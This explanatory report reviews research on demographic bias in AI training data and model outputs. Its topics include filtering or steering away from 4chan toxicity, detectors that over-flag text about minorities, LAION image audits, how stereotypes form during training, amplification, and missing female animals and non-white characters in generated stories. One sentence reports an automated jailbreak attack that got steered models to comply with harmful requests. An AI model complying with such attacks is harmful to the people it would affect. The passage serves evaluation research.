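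Li and colleagues first tested this idea on a toy model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. They defined a pattern's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other pattern. Overlap is the absolute value of the cosine between two patterns' directions, so it is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they lie on the same line. Patterns that were rare in training were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of them.

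The evidence from the one-billion-parameter models supports the same conclusion, but only modestly. The team trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a small component of the network. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the clean model. The 4chan model also had more heads with very high accuracy, which matters because steering acted on only the 30 most accurate of the 384 heads.

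None of this shows that training on 4chan data reduces demographic bias. ToxiGen's passages are about minorities, so the lower scores are relevant, but a model that made every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man could still get a perfect toxicity score. Li and colleagues also listed the 50 words and word fragments closest to each model's toxicity direction. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's list includes "Gay". Steering away from that direction could make a model avoid mentioning these groups at all, which would replace abuse with under-representation, but the researchers did not test for this.

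The models were also very small. The ones trained on clean data scored 31% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score about 25%. The best share of abusive text for a large model could be far from 10%, and Li and colleagues say developers should find it by experiment.

### Filters that remove the wrong text

Filtering has a drawback whether or not 4chan is useful. Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and three more on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. The strictest filter removed every document that scored above 0.05 and kept only 22% of the collection. It reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries from a harmless opening from 44% to 17%.

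But the filtered models were worse at predicting text, especially text by or about certain groups. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors roughly equally well, while the filtered models did worse on sentences about the women. Among the ethnic groups tested, performance fell most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted better than text about European Americans. The original model already predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

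The likely cause is the detector. Gehman and colleagues note that toxicity detectors overestimate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences like "I'm a gay man". A developer who uses the same detector to filter the data and to grade the model will have trouble noticing this mistake. Welbl and colleagues found the word "gay" in 30.2% of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5. Human raters judged most of the high-scoring text from strongly treated models to be harmless.

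The June 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, which found that filters and guardrails flag some groups too often, covers more recent systems. Its sentences come from 102,727 English documents in a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. The researchers found mentions of gender and origin partly by looking up named people in the database Wikidata. These are the percentages of sentences flagged, among those that at least one filter had already caught:

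| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Shutterstock (list of sexual words) | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Dolma (toxicity classifier) | 23.5 | 25.5 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| HateBERT (abuse classifier) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 |
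| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 |

Among the filters, the list of sexual words accounts for almost all of the difference. Developers used this list to build C4, and it can remove a sex-education page along with pornography. All three guardrails show a difference in the same direction. The pattern is most extreme for Central Americans, with the word list flagging 99.3% of sentences and Llama Guard 95.9%. These figures do not separate sentences that sexualised Central Americans from those that used a listed word innocently.

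Every sentence in the table had already set off a filter, so the audit cannot show how much more ordinary text about women than about men a developer would lose. Two linguistics students reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept most of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. But the sample deliberately included extra cases on which the systems disagreed, so the error rate across everything the systems flag may be lower.

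Some mistakes were clear, such as when Dolma flagged a description of how to examine a wart, but others depended on values. The students marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, and marked 22 to keep because removing them would make sex workers less visible. The published example for each judgment is an advertisement for sexual services.

### Remove it, or keep it with a label?

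Removing 4chan data still works if later corrections fail. Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained on clean data, so anyone who disabled the treatment would get the more toxic model. Li and colleagues cite research in which even well-meant fine-tuning undid much of a model's safety training. A developer that releases a model for other companies to fine-tune therefore has good reason to leave 4chan out.

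A developer that keeps control of the finished model has more reason to keep some abusive text. In one test, an automated attack got the strongly steered 4chan model to comply with harmful requests 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the strongly steered clean model. Models also need examples of abuse to recognise it. Welbl and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier built on their strictest model's internal activity was less accurate, scoring 0.73 instead of 0.78 on a standard measure. HateBERT could learn from posts in Reddit communities banned for abuse only because someone had kept them.

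As a compromise, a developer can leave passages in the training data but label them by toxicity, then ask the finished model for non-toxic text. Li and colleagues tested two versions of this method, both from earlier research. The two versions cut toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1 on the web sentences. Gehman and colleagues had also had little success with labels on GPT-2, which reduced the chance of a toxic continuation after a harmless opening from 48% to 44%.

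The labels usually come from the same biased detectors. If a detector marks a gay man's account of his wedding as toxic, the model may learn to leave out such accounts whenever a user asks for polite text. But a wrong label is easier to fix than a deletion, because the developer still has the passage and can score it again with a better detector.

For most developers, dropping a board devoted to abuse is probably safer than running a strict detector over the whole web, because it keeps the many other pages where minorities write about their own lives. The effect still needs testing, since removing Reddit from one training mix shifted a model's bias scores unevenly. A developer that does use a detector or word list should first run it on a random sample of ordinary sentences about each group and compare how often it flags them. This takes little work and would show before training whether,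 for example, a list discards far more text about women than about men.

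## How does a pattern in the data become model behaviour?

Most demographic patterns exist only across many documents. A model learns to predict that a nurse is a woman because its training data contains more sentences about female nurses than about male ones. It learns this the same way it learns which preposition follows a verb.

### From word counts to a preference

Suppose a collection contains 1,000,000 sentences. "Nurse" occurs in 1,000 of them, "she" in 200,000 and "he" in 300,000. Of the sentences with "nurse", 600 also contain "she" and 100 also contain "he".

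To see whether 600 is a lot, compare it with chance. "She" occurs in a fifth of all sentences, so if the two words had nothing to do with each other, "she" would turn up in about 200 of the 1,000 nurse sentences. "He" would turn up in about 300. The association score, or pointwise mutual information (PMI), is the logarithm of the actual frequency divided by the one expected by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

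| Pair | Sentences expected by chance | Actual sentences | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" and "she" | 200 | 600 | 3 | +1.58 |
| "nurse" and "he" | 300 | 100 | 1/3 | −1.58 |

A score of 0 means that two words meet as often as chance would predict, and each extra point doubles the ratio.

A language model never calculates this score. During pre-training it receives the beginning of a text and gives every possible next word a probability. The training program then works out a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that really came next, and adjusts the model to make the penalty smaller. To keep the example simple, assume that 700 of the nurse sentences begin "The nurse said that" and continue with "she" (600 times) or "he" (100 times). If the model gives "she" a probability of p and "he" the rest, the total penalty is:

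−600 log₂ p − 100 log₂ (1 − p)

The average penalty is smallest, at 0.59, when p is 600/700, or about 86%, so the model learns to prefer "she" by roughly 6 to 1. An even split would raise the penalty to 1. A 99% probability for "she" would raise it to 0.96, because the 100 sentences with "he" would then carry large penalties. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the data, and penalises exaggerating the pattern almost as heavily as ignoring it.

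The exaggeration can come later, when a program picks each word using the model's probabilities. If it picks at random in proportion to them, 86% of the nurses will be "she". If it always picks the most likely word, all of them will be. Many products fall between the two by using a setting called temperature, which favours likely words when it is below 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so 6 to 1 becomes 36 to 1, and 97% of the nurses will be "she". The model's probabilities before this adjustment are the same in all three cases.

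### Counting the people in LAION-400M

Testing this on real models requires training data that researchers can inspect. For image models, they often use LAION, a series of public collections of web images and their accompanying text. That text often doesn't mention the gender or race of the people shown, so counting words isn't enough. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) therefore used software to label the people in the images.

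The team's copy of the collection had 376 million of the original 400 million or so image-caption pairs. An object detector drew a box around every person it found, 276.8 million in all. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels didn't reliably match human ones below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. A human annotator checked the boxes on 200 images and found no mistakes in 82.5% of them. In another 10%, the detector had boxed something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed somebody.

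For gender, three vision-language models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team selected 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed (for some of the mixed ones, two out of three was enough) and trained a smaller classifier on most of them. The classifier gave the agreed label for 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing. This figure overstates its accuracy because the test left out most of the hardest boxes, those on which the models disagreed. Its accuracy on two other datasets was 95% and 90%.

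The race classifier used seven groups and a similar method, except that the team first searched for captions containing related countries and terms. It scored 87.4% on its own test. Two people then labelled 648 images. In this sample, the gender classifier never labelled a man as a woman or the reverse, though it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing where the people had answered "unclear". For race, the classifier's agreement with the people averaged 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.65. The race classifier is therefore about as reliable as a person, and some of its apparent mistakes are differences of opinion about what race somebody appears to be.

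About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Only 17% of the images show both men and women, so captions usually describe a scene with one gender. This makes it easy for a model to associate the caption's words with that gender. About 28% of the boxes show white people, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. The classifier could not assign a race in more than half the boxes, so white people are a majority of those it did assign.

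Girrbach and colleagues then searched for captions that contain any of 63 words related to crime, and compared each group's share of those images with its share overall:

| Group | Change in share among crime-word images | Equivalent association score |
|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | +0.65 |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | +1.61 |
| Black | +51% | +0.59 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | +0.26 |
| Latino | +19% | +0.25 |
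| South Asian | +13% | +0.18 |
| White | −22% | −0.36 |
| East Asian | −22% | −0.36 |

The last column is converted from their percentages, which measure the same ratio as PMI. People who look Middle Eastern are about three times as common in these images as chance would predict, so the link between them and crime words is as strong as the one between "nurse" and "she" in the example. A caption with a crime word may describe a victim or a detective, and the count doesn't separate them from suspects. However, a simple measure of tone gave a similar result. Negative wording appeared in 40% of the captions for Middle Eastern people, a higher share than for any other group.

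The team also used PMI to find the topics most strongly tied to each combination of gender and race. These included Islam, firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men; markets and fruit for Southeast Asian women; and beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers for white women. The topics come from descriptions that a vision-language model wrote for each person, so some of them may reflect that model's tendencies more than what the pictures show.

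### A second audit, of LAION-5B

The larger LAION-5B, which supplied the training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion, is skewed in similar ways. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million of its image addresses and could retrieve 46% of them. They found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse and ran two independent classifiers on them.

One classifier labelled 57% to 61% of the faces as men, and the other more than 70%. Both labelled 50% to 60% of the faces as white. Adults aged 20 to 39 were heavily over-represented in both sets of results, although the researchers compared age groups with equal shares rather than census figures. Women were over-represented among younger people and men among older people. The change came at age 30 with one classifier and 40 with the other, because one tends to estimate older ages. Black women were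 slightly more common than expected in one classifier's results and less common than expected in the other's.

A third program estimated facial expressions. The faces it labelled angry were disproportionately male, and those it labelled happy were disproportionately female. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link, the link between anger and men scored 0.42 and the link between happiness and women scored 0.19. The program could be more likely to label a man's face angry than a woman's with the same expression, so the true link between anger and men in the pictures may be weaker. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that such tools introduce their own biases.

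Adding other languages to the English data in LAION-5B did very little to reduce demographic imbalance. The multilingual part had somewhat more older people and more racial variety than the English part, but an even higher share of men.

### How closely image models follow the data

An imbalance in a dataset doesn't prove that a model has learned it. Girrbach and colleagues tested the connection between data imbalance and model behaviour for gender. They took words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", from two published lists and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions, which left 2,261 words from one list and 356 from the other. For each word, they took the images that show only women or only men and used the share with women as the measure of the dataset's bias.

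They compared it first with CLIP, a type of model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption end up close together. Cosine similarity measures how close they are. For a word c, a set F of pictures of women and a set M of pictures of men, CLIP's bias is:

d(c) = [ average cos(F, c) − average cos(M, c) ] / standard deviation of cos(F and M together, c)

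If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.25 to the women's pictures and 0.23 to the men's, with a standard deviation of 0.02, its d would be (0.25 − 0.23) / 0.02 = 1. A positive d means the word is closer to the women's pictures. Dividing by the standard deviation puts words on the same scale even when some have more widely spread similarities than others.

For Stable Diffusion, they generated pictures of each kind of person, aiming for 100 showing one person of recognisable gender, and counted the women. They then plotted each model's bias against the dataset's, with one point per word, and fitted a straight line. R², which measures how well the line fits, was between 0.57 and 0.71 for CLIP on the longer list, depending on which pictures of men and women they used. It was 0.64 and 0.63 for two versions of Stable Diffusion.

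Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the data predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias. That figure is R². Some words lean strongly female in a model and others strongly male, and R² is the share of this variation across words that a straight line based on the dataset's figures explains. It doesn't mean that 60–70% of stereotyped pictures come from the data, or that balancing the data would remove that much bias.

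R² also doesn't measure how large the bias is. Suppose women appear in 40%, 50% and 60% of the training pictures for three jobs, but in 20%, 50% and 80% of a model's output. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so R² is 1, yet the output for the first and third jobs is three times as far from an even split as the training data.

The straight line leaves 30–40% of the variation unexplained, and curves improve the fit by only one to three percentage points. The researchers suspect that indirect links account for some of the rest, since a word that seldom appears beside women may often appear beside other words that do. Measurement error must also play a part, because a share estimated from 100 pictures can easily be several points off, and Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, not from LAION-400M.

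The same analysis for race was inconclusive because people who aren't white are under-represented in the data, so too few of the words appeared often enough with them. The crime-word figures therefore describe the dataset, and the study doesn't show how strongly models take up those associations.

### When text models learn stereotypes

Text models, unlike LAION, offer a record of training from start to finish. In a November 2026 study, Yahia and colleagues tested copies saved during training, which show when stereotypes appear. Their score is the share of sentence pairs in which a model assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability, so 50% should mean no overall preference.

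In Pythia 1B, a small open model, the score on one set of 1,677 pairs rose from 43.6% before training to 51.9% after 4,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and ended at 55.9%. About two-thirds of the rise therefore came in the first 3% of training, when the model was also quickly getting better at predicting ordinary text.

Before training, Pythia scored 43.6% overall and only 21.5% on pairs about sexual orientation, although a model that has learned nothing should score about 50%. The paired sentences probably differ in length or wording in ways that affect even a model with random weights. A score below 50% is therefore weak evidence that a model has avoided a stereotype, and the change in score during training is more informative than the final score.

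To find out where the preference came from, the team calculated association scores between words in samples of the models' training text. They counted two words as occurring together if they appeared within 40 words of each other. For a pair of sentences, one calling Italians lazy and the other calling them diligent, they subtracted the score for "Italy" and "diligent" from the score for "Italy" and "lazy". They then checked whether the model showed a stronger stereotyped preference on pairs with a larger difference, after controlling for word frequency and sentence length.

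There was no such relationship before training. From step 2,000 onwards, the relationship was positive and statistically significant in both model families and on both sets of test sentences. This is a correlation, but its timing supports the explanation in the nurse example, that a model learns stereotypes along with the other patterns in how words occur together.

#### Random seeds and data mixes

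Two models trained on identical data can still differ, because training starts from random numbers and shuffles the documents. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in the random seed, which sets both the starting numbers and the document order. Their overall scores on the 1,677 pairs ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. The range was much wider for stereotypes about physical appearance, from 45.8% to 65.3%, but only 72 pairs cover that topic, so the gap is 14 pairs.

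They also compared 25 models with one billion parameters each, trained on different mixes of data. Overall scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on the first set of sentences and from 59.4% to 63.7% on the second, which are small differences for collections with such different contents. The effects of mixing collections were also unpredictable. A model trained on one blend of two collections scored 63.5% on the second set, although models trained on each collection alone scored 61.0% and 61.9%. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised the score on the first set by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

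One of the mixes left out Reddit:

| Training mix | First set of sentences | Second set of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7, with Reddit | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| Dolma 1.7, without Reddit | 56.29% | 60.40% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so neither change is distinguishable from zero. Scores for gender moved closer to 50% on both sets, while scores for race moved in opposite directions. Adding 4chan posts made a model more toxic, but stereotypes, unlike insults, are not concentrated on certain boards. News reports, novels and shop listings also mention more female nurses than male ones, so removing a single source does not remove this pattern from the data.

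#### What post-training leaves behind

Overall scores barely changed during post-training, so Yahia and colleagues looked inside three small models to find out why. They added random noise to the model's representation of the group's name, such as "Italy", which weakened the stereotyped preference. They then restored the original activity at one point in the network at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. The same points mattered before and after post-training. Activity copied from the pre-trained model into the post-trained one restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did.

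They conclude that effective debiasing must happen during pre-training. That goes further than their evidence, because they studied ordinary post-training and didn't test a method designed to remove stereotypes. The models were also fairly small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the main tests score preferences between ready-made sentences, not what a model writes for a user. The team also tried a question-and-answer test, but the smaller models tended to pick particular answer letters regardless of the question, which hid any bias in the answers.

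### Why output can be more skewed than the data

Amplification means that a skew is larger in the model's output than in its training data or in society. Comparing the output with the training data isolates what the model adds, while comparing it with society shows the combined effect of the data and the model.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the training data of an early version of OLMo, an open text model, with the text it generated. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from the training data and counted words for men and women in the sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men. They then gave the pre-trained model and two post-trained versions neutral prompts about the same occupations to continue or answer, producing over 3 million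 texts.

The paper measures the average distance from an even split between genders. This was 0.25 in the data, equivalent to a ratio of 75 to 25, and 0.35 in the pre-trained model's output, equivalent to 85 to 15, so the model reproduced the pattern and made it stronger. Some of the increase may come from how the texts were counted. For the output, the paper uses whole texts and discards any that contain words for both genders, so a text with one "she" among many uses of "he" would be excluded.

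Word selection turned 86% into 100% in the nurse example, but it had little effect in tests by Thaler and colleagues. The four settings they tried, together with the type of prompt, explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women. None of those settings always chose the most likely word, so the study didn't cover the extreme case. In the later OLMo 3, Gadhia and colleagues found that lower temperatures raised the odds of a female character. That is consistent with the model's existing lean towards women in many of the jobs they tested, because lower temperatures favour words that are already likely.

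#### The amplification paradox

It is puzzling that a model would amplify the bias in its data if training rewards it for matching that data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) argued that much of this amplification, at least in image models, comes from an unfair comparison between generated images and training images. They generated pictures of 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion and compared them with training images whose captions named the same occupation.

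Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. Amplification is the increase in distance from 50%, which here is 15 percentage points (from 25 to 40). But the prompt was something like "A photo of the face of an engineer", and many training captions are more specific. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated the gender, compared with 30% of those for men. Among the training images of engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images, so the model had learned from these images what to generate when a prompt doesn't specify gender.

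Captions and prompts differ in other ways too. "President" in a caption may refer to the head of a company or a local association, while the model tends to respond to the bare word with a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues corrected for such differences step by step. These are the averages across occupations:

| Comparison | Amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
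| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, only where the caption states no gender | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 understates what the model adds because it includes captions such as "female mechanic", where the model only had to follow instructions and did so 98% of the time. The figure of 2.05 is a better estimate, but it applies to prompts that few users would write. All the averages leave out occupations that leaned towards one gender in the data and the other in the output.

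This explains much of the apparent amplification, but the result is still harmful. A user who asks for an engineer gets a woman only one time in ten, however the training captions were worded. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the gap by rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts. A company testing a finished product should use the short, vague requests its customers type, and should vary the wording, because "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

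#### What is still unexplained

Even with both restrictions, 4.35 points remain, and for prompts that began "A portrait photo of" the figure was 8.72. Part of the remainder may come from the component that processes the prompt. Stable Diffusion uses an already trained one from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data isn't public, so outside researchers can't check that data for associations the component may have learned.

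Another possible cause is guidance, a setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on celebrity faces and on fashion photographs, then had them generate pictures without guidance or prompts. They compared how often various features appeared in the training pictures and in the generated ones. The average difference fell to 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for clothes when the features were clear-cut, but was at least 3.25 and 4.73 when they were a matter of degree.

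Zhang and colleagues trace the larger differences partly to the classifier that labelled the pictures. If many faces lie close to the line between two labels, a slight change in the generated faces changes many of the labels. The same could happen in any audit that sorts people into age bands or racial groups. The study's results suggest that an image generator on its own adds little skew, which makes prompts and guidance more likely causes. But Zhang and colleagues didn't switch guidance back on to measure its effect, and most of the features they studied weren't demographic.

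The effects of post-training are even harder to explain from the data. Thaler and colleagues found that the final version of OLMo over-represented women in most occupations, even though both sets of post-training data mentioned men more often. They point out that the preferred answers were less skewed towards men than the rejected ones, and training the model away from the rejected answers may have pushed it towards women.

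To find out why OLMo 3 wrote about more female characters after fine-tuning, Gadhia and colleagues examined the fine-tuning data, which is used before any training on preferences. Words for women were 7.7% more common there than words for men, but the passages that mention the 15 occupations in their test were mostly about men. Neither finding accounts for the jump in female characters. The ranking of jobs stayed close to the stereotype, with secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women and mechanics and carpenters the least. Word counts seem to predict that ranking much better than they predict how many women a finished model will write about.

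## Who is missing from what models produce?

A company can find out who is missing from a model's output without seeing the training data. It gives the model requests that don't specify a person's demographic group, counts how often each group appears, and compares the counts with a baseline. The choices it makes at each step can change the result.

### How to measure a shortage

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) measured how often four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion show women in 20 occupations. They wrote five requests per occupation, such as "a photo of a scientist" and "a headshot of a scientist", without mentioning gender. Each version generated 20 images per request, for a total of 100 per occupation from each version and 8,000 overall. The program DeepFace labelled each image as showing a man or a woman, and the researchers compared the totals with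 US labour statistics for 2023.

The simplest way to express such a comparison is a representation ratio:

representation ratio = group's share of the output / group's share of the baseline

A ratio of 1 means the group appears as often as in the baseline. In the US statistics, 48% of scientists are women. Women made up 1% to 18% of the generated scientists, depending on the model. For the best model, the ratio is 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375, so women appear a little over a third as often as in the baseline. For the worst model, the ratio is 0.02.

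If 18 of 100 images show women, the 95% interval for the model's true share runs from about 12% to 27%, which puts the ratio between 0.24 and 0.56, so chance can't explain the shortage. But the interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the baseline, which depends on the fields "scientist" is taken to cover. Women are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. If the best model's pictures all showed physicists, its ratio would be 0.9, but the worst model's ratio would still be far too low.

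Testers need larger samples to tell whether a model leaves out a small group. If a tester uses a baseline of 1.6% for non-binary people, a model that matched it exactly would still produce none in a fifth of 100-image samples. The tester would need to see none in about 190 images before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Men appeared in 76.4% of Gupta and Brown's images. Even in the ten occupations the researchers class as historically female, such as nursing and teaching, 57.6% of the images showed men. Women are 92% of US hair stylists but only 31% of those generated by SDXL, the third of the four Stable Diffusion versions. The share of men was 77.0% in the oldest version, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in the newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In that newest version, 98% of pilots were still men.

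The Stable Diffusion models are now old. Gupta and Brown also generated 100 images for five occupations with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, and 68.5% showed men, compared with 84.5% for the older models. But they chose those five occupations because Stable Diffusion did worst on them, so the comparison favors any other model.

#### What to do with unclear cases

DeepFace had to label every person as a man or a woman. One of the researchers checked 50 images and agreed with 48 of the labels, but a forced choice hides the cases where nobody could be sure. If 100 pictures of surgeons show 20 who are clearly women, 40 who are clearly men and 40 whose masks and caps make it unclear, women are 33% of the identifiable surgeons, but their share of all 100 could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Forced labels reduce this range to a single figure that looks more certain than it is. It is better to report the unclear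 cases separately, along with the lowest and highest shares they allow.

The labels also describe how a person looks to the labeller. A generated person has no identity to check the labels against, so a tester can measure only how viewers are likely to perceive that person.

### The missing female animals

Finkley and colleagues studied stories about talking animals, which labour statistics don't cover, partly because developers were unlikely to have trained their models for that case. They asked each of six models to finish a story about an animal setting off somewhere, using up to three sentences. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the models' temperature setting, and collected 50 stories for every combination, 23,800 in total.

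The researchers used pronouns to determine each animal's gender. A program worked out which pronouns referred to the animal, so that a "she" referring to a farmer wouldn't cause a bear to be counted as female. In a check of 200 stories, the program missed no female animals, but a fifth of those it labelled female were not. The real number may therefore be even lower than the 513 they report.

| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of animals with a gender |
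|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People (river only) | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The last column follows from the others. More than half of the female animals were cats, including all nine that Mistral produced. Only Claude produced at least one female for each of the seven animals. Temperature and destination made little difference overall.

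Published children's books are also skewed, but much less than the models' stories. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, of 300 popular books. Most of the 13 most common animals were usually male. Frogs and wolves were male over 90% of the time, while cats, ducks and birds leaned slightly female. Nield's *'Virtually Absent'* (2026) reports that the books had about two male animals for every female one. The ratio was about three to one when people continued the river story and nearly 19 to one when models did.

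The comparison with books is loose because the prompt never mentioned children and the stories were only three sentences long. The comparison with people is closer, but people received only the river version of the prompt. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, and the share in the human stories was nearly five times as high. The paper's figure of six times compares the human river stories with the models' stories from all four settings. Models released since then may behave differently.

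### Is a neutral character a failure?

Finkley and colleagues argue that gender neutrality is part of the problem. They suspect that developers trained the models to avoid specifying gender when it is unclear, to reduce bias, and that this nearly erased female characters while leaving many male ones. Walsh calls this explanation a hypothesis.

Neutrality seems to explain less than half of the shortage of female animals. In the river stories, 2.8% of the models' animals were female, compared with 13.4% of people's. The models left 65.6% of their animals without a gender, while people left 46.7%. If the models had divided the remaining animals between male and female as people did, 8.7% of all their animals would have been female, so the extra neutrality would account for 4.7 points of the gap. The other 5.9 points come from the models choosing "he" over "she" more often than people did. The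 most neutral model, OLMo 3, also had the most even split, while GPT-5.1, the least neutral, had one of the least even.

This calculation assumes that neutral language replaces "he" and "she" equally often, which may be wrong. The models used neutral language for cats much more often than people did (88.6% against 52.7%), and cats were the animal that people most often referred to as female. For dogs, the models used neutral language less often than people did. If "it" mostly replaces "she", neutral language reduces female representation more than the calculation suggests.

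Many readers may imagine a male when a story calls a bear "it", although the word doesn't insult anyone and leaves a child free to imagine a girl. People who had to continue a story about an animal of no stated gender wrote "he" three times as often as "she". The models also didn't use neutral language to include non-binary characters. Nield reports that 3% of the human stories used "they" for the animal, whereas the models did so only twice in 23,800 stories.

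Ungendered characters are probably best treated as a failure when they replace one group more than another. A tester can check this by counting male, female and ungendered characters separately and setting limits on both the male-to-female ratio and the female share of all characters. A developer who looked only at the female share could push OLMo 3 to use more pronouns and make its output more like GPT-5.1's.

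### Missing racial groups

Measuring race in stories is harder because a short story rarely states it. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues inferred it from characters' first names. They collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from five 2023 models. Half the stories came from neutral prompts, such as a request for a story about an American student who excels in science class. To link names to race, they mainly used the records of 27 million Florida voters who had reported their race. About 75% of the voters named Sarah are white, so each Sarah in a story counts as 0.75 of a white character, and the remaining 0.25 goes to other groups.

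White characters made up 71% to 84% of the casts in neutral stories, depending on the model and the kind of story, while white people make up 59% of the US population. In stories about work, the representation ratio was 1.34 for white characters, 0.66 for Pacific Islanders and 0.22 for people with Middle Eastern or North African names. Characters with non-binary pronouns had a ratio of 0.10.

Splitting each name among racial groups by probability can hide a group's absence. If a model called every character Sarah, the cast would still count as a quarter non-white. Pacific Islanders had the highest ratio of any minority in the work stories, at 0.66, but the models produced hardly any names with more than a 24% chance of belonging to a Pacific Islander. The ratio comes almost entirely from small fractions of names that probably belong to people from other groups. The names themselves are more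 revealing for readers. In 75,000 neutral classroom stories, Sarah appeared 11,699 times, Maria appeared 550 times and Ahmed never appeared.

A more recent study, *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite for white people. Four models wrote over 1.5 million profiles of US workers in 41 occupations, with fields for gender and ethnicity. The share of white workers in the profiles was 31 percentage points lower than in labour statistics, and the share of Black workers was 9 points lower. The share of Hispanic workers was 17 points higher, and that of Asian workers 12 points higher.

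Some of the 31 points may come from a difference in counting. The US statistics count a person who is both Hispanic and white in both groups, while the models usually gave only one label. The low share of Black workers is harder to explain this way.

The two studies used different models, but the form of the request probably also matters. A profile with a field for ethnicity makes the model choose one, and it may then avoid the most obvious answer. A story request lets it write about Sarah without stating her ethnicity. A company should therefore test the format that its product uses, because a model that does well on profiles may still do poorly on stories.

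Gupta and Brown's program labelled 59.1% of the people in generated images white, close to the white share of the US population. It labelled 9.7% Black, about 0.7 times the Black share of the population. The proportion labelled white rose from 56.7% in the oldest model to 62.0% in the newest. Gupta and Brown didn't compare the racial makeup of each job with labour statistics.

*VABench* (2025), a set of tests for models that generate video with sound, reports that Google's Veo 3 mostly produced people who looked white, while Seedance, from an Asian developer, mostly produced people who looked Asian. The paper suggests that each developer's training data may have come largely from its own region. It bases the pattern on looking through samples and gives no counts, so the pattern still needs a proper test. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) examined gender in OpenAI's Sora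 because earlier bias research had concentrated on text and still images.

### Region, age and disability

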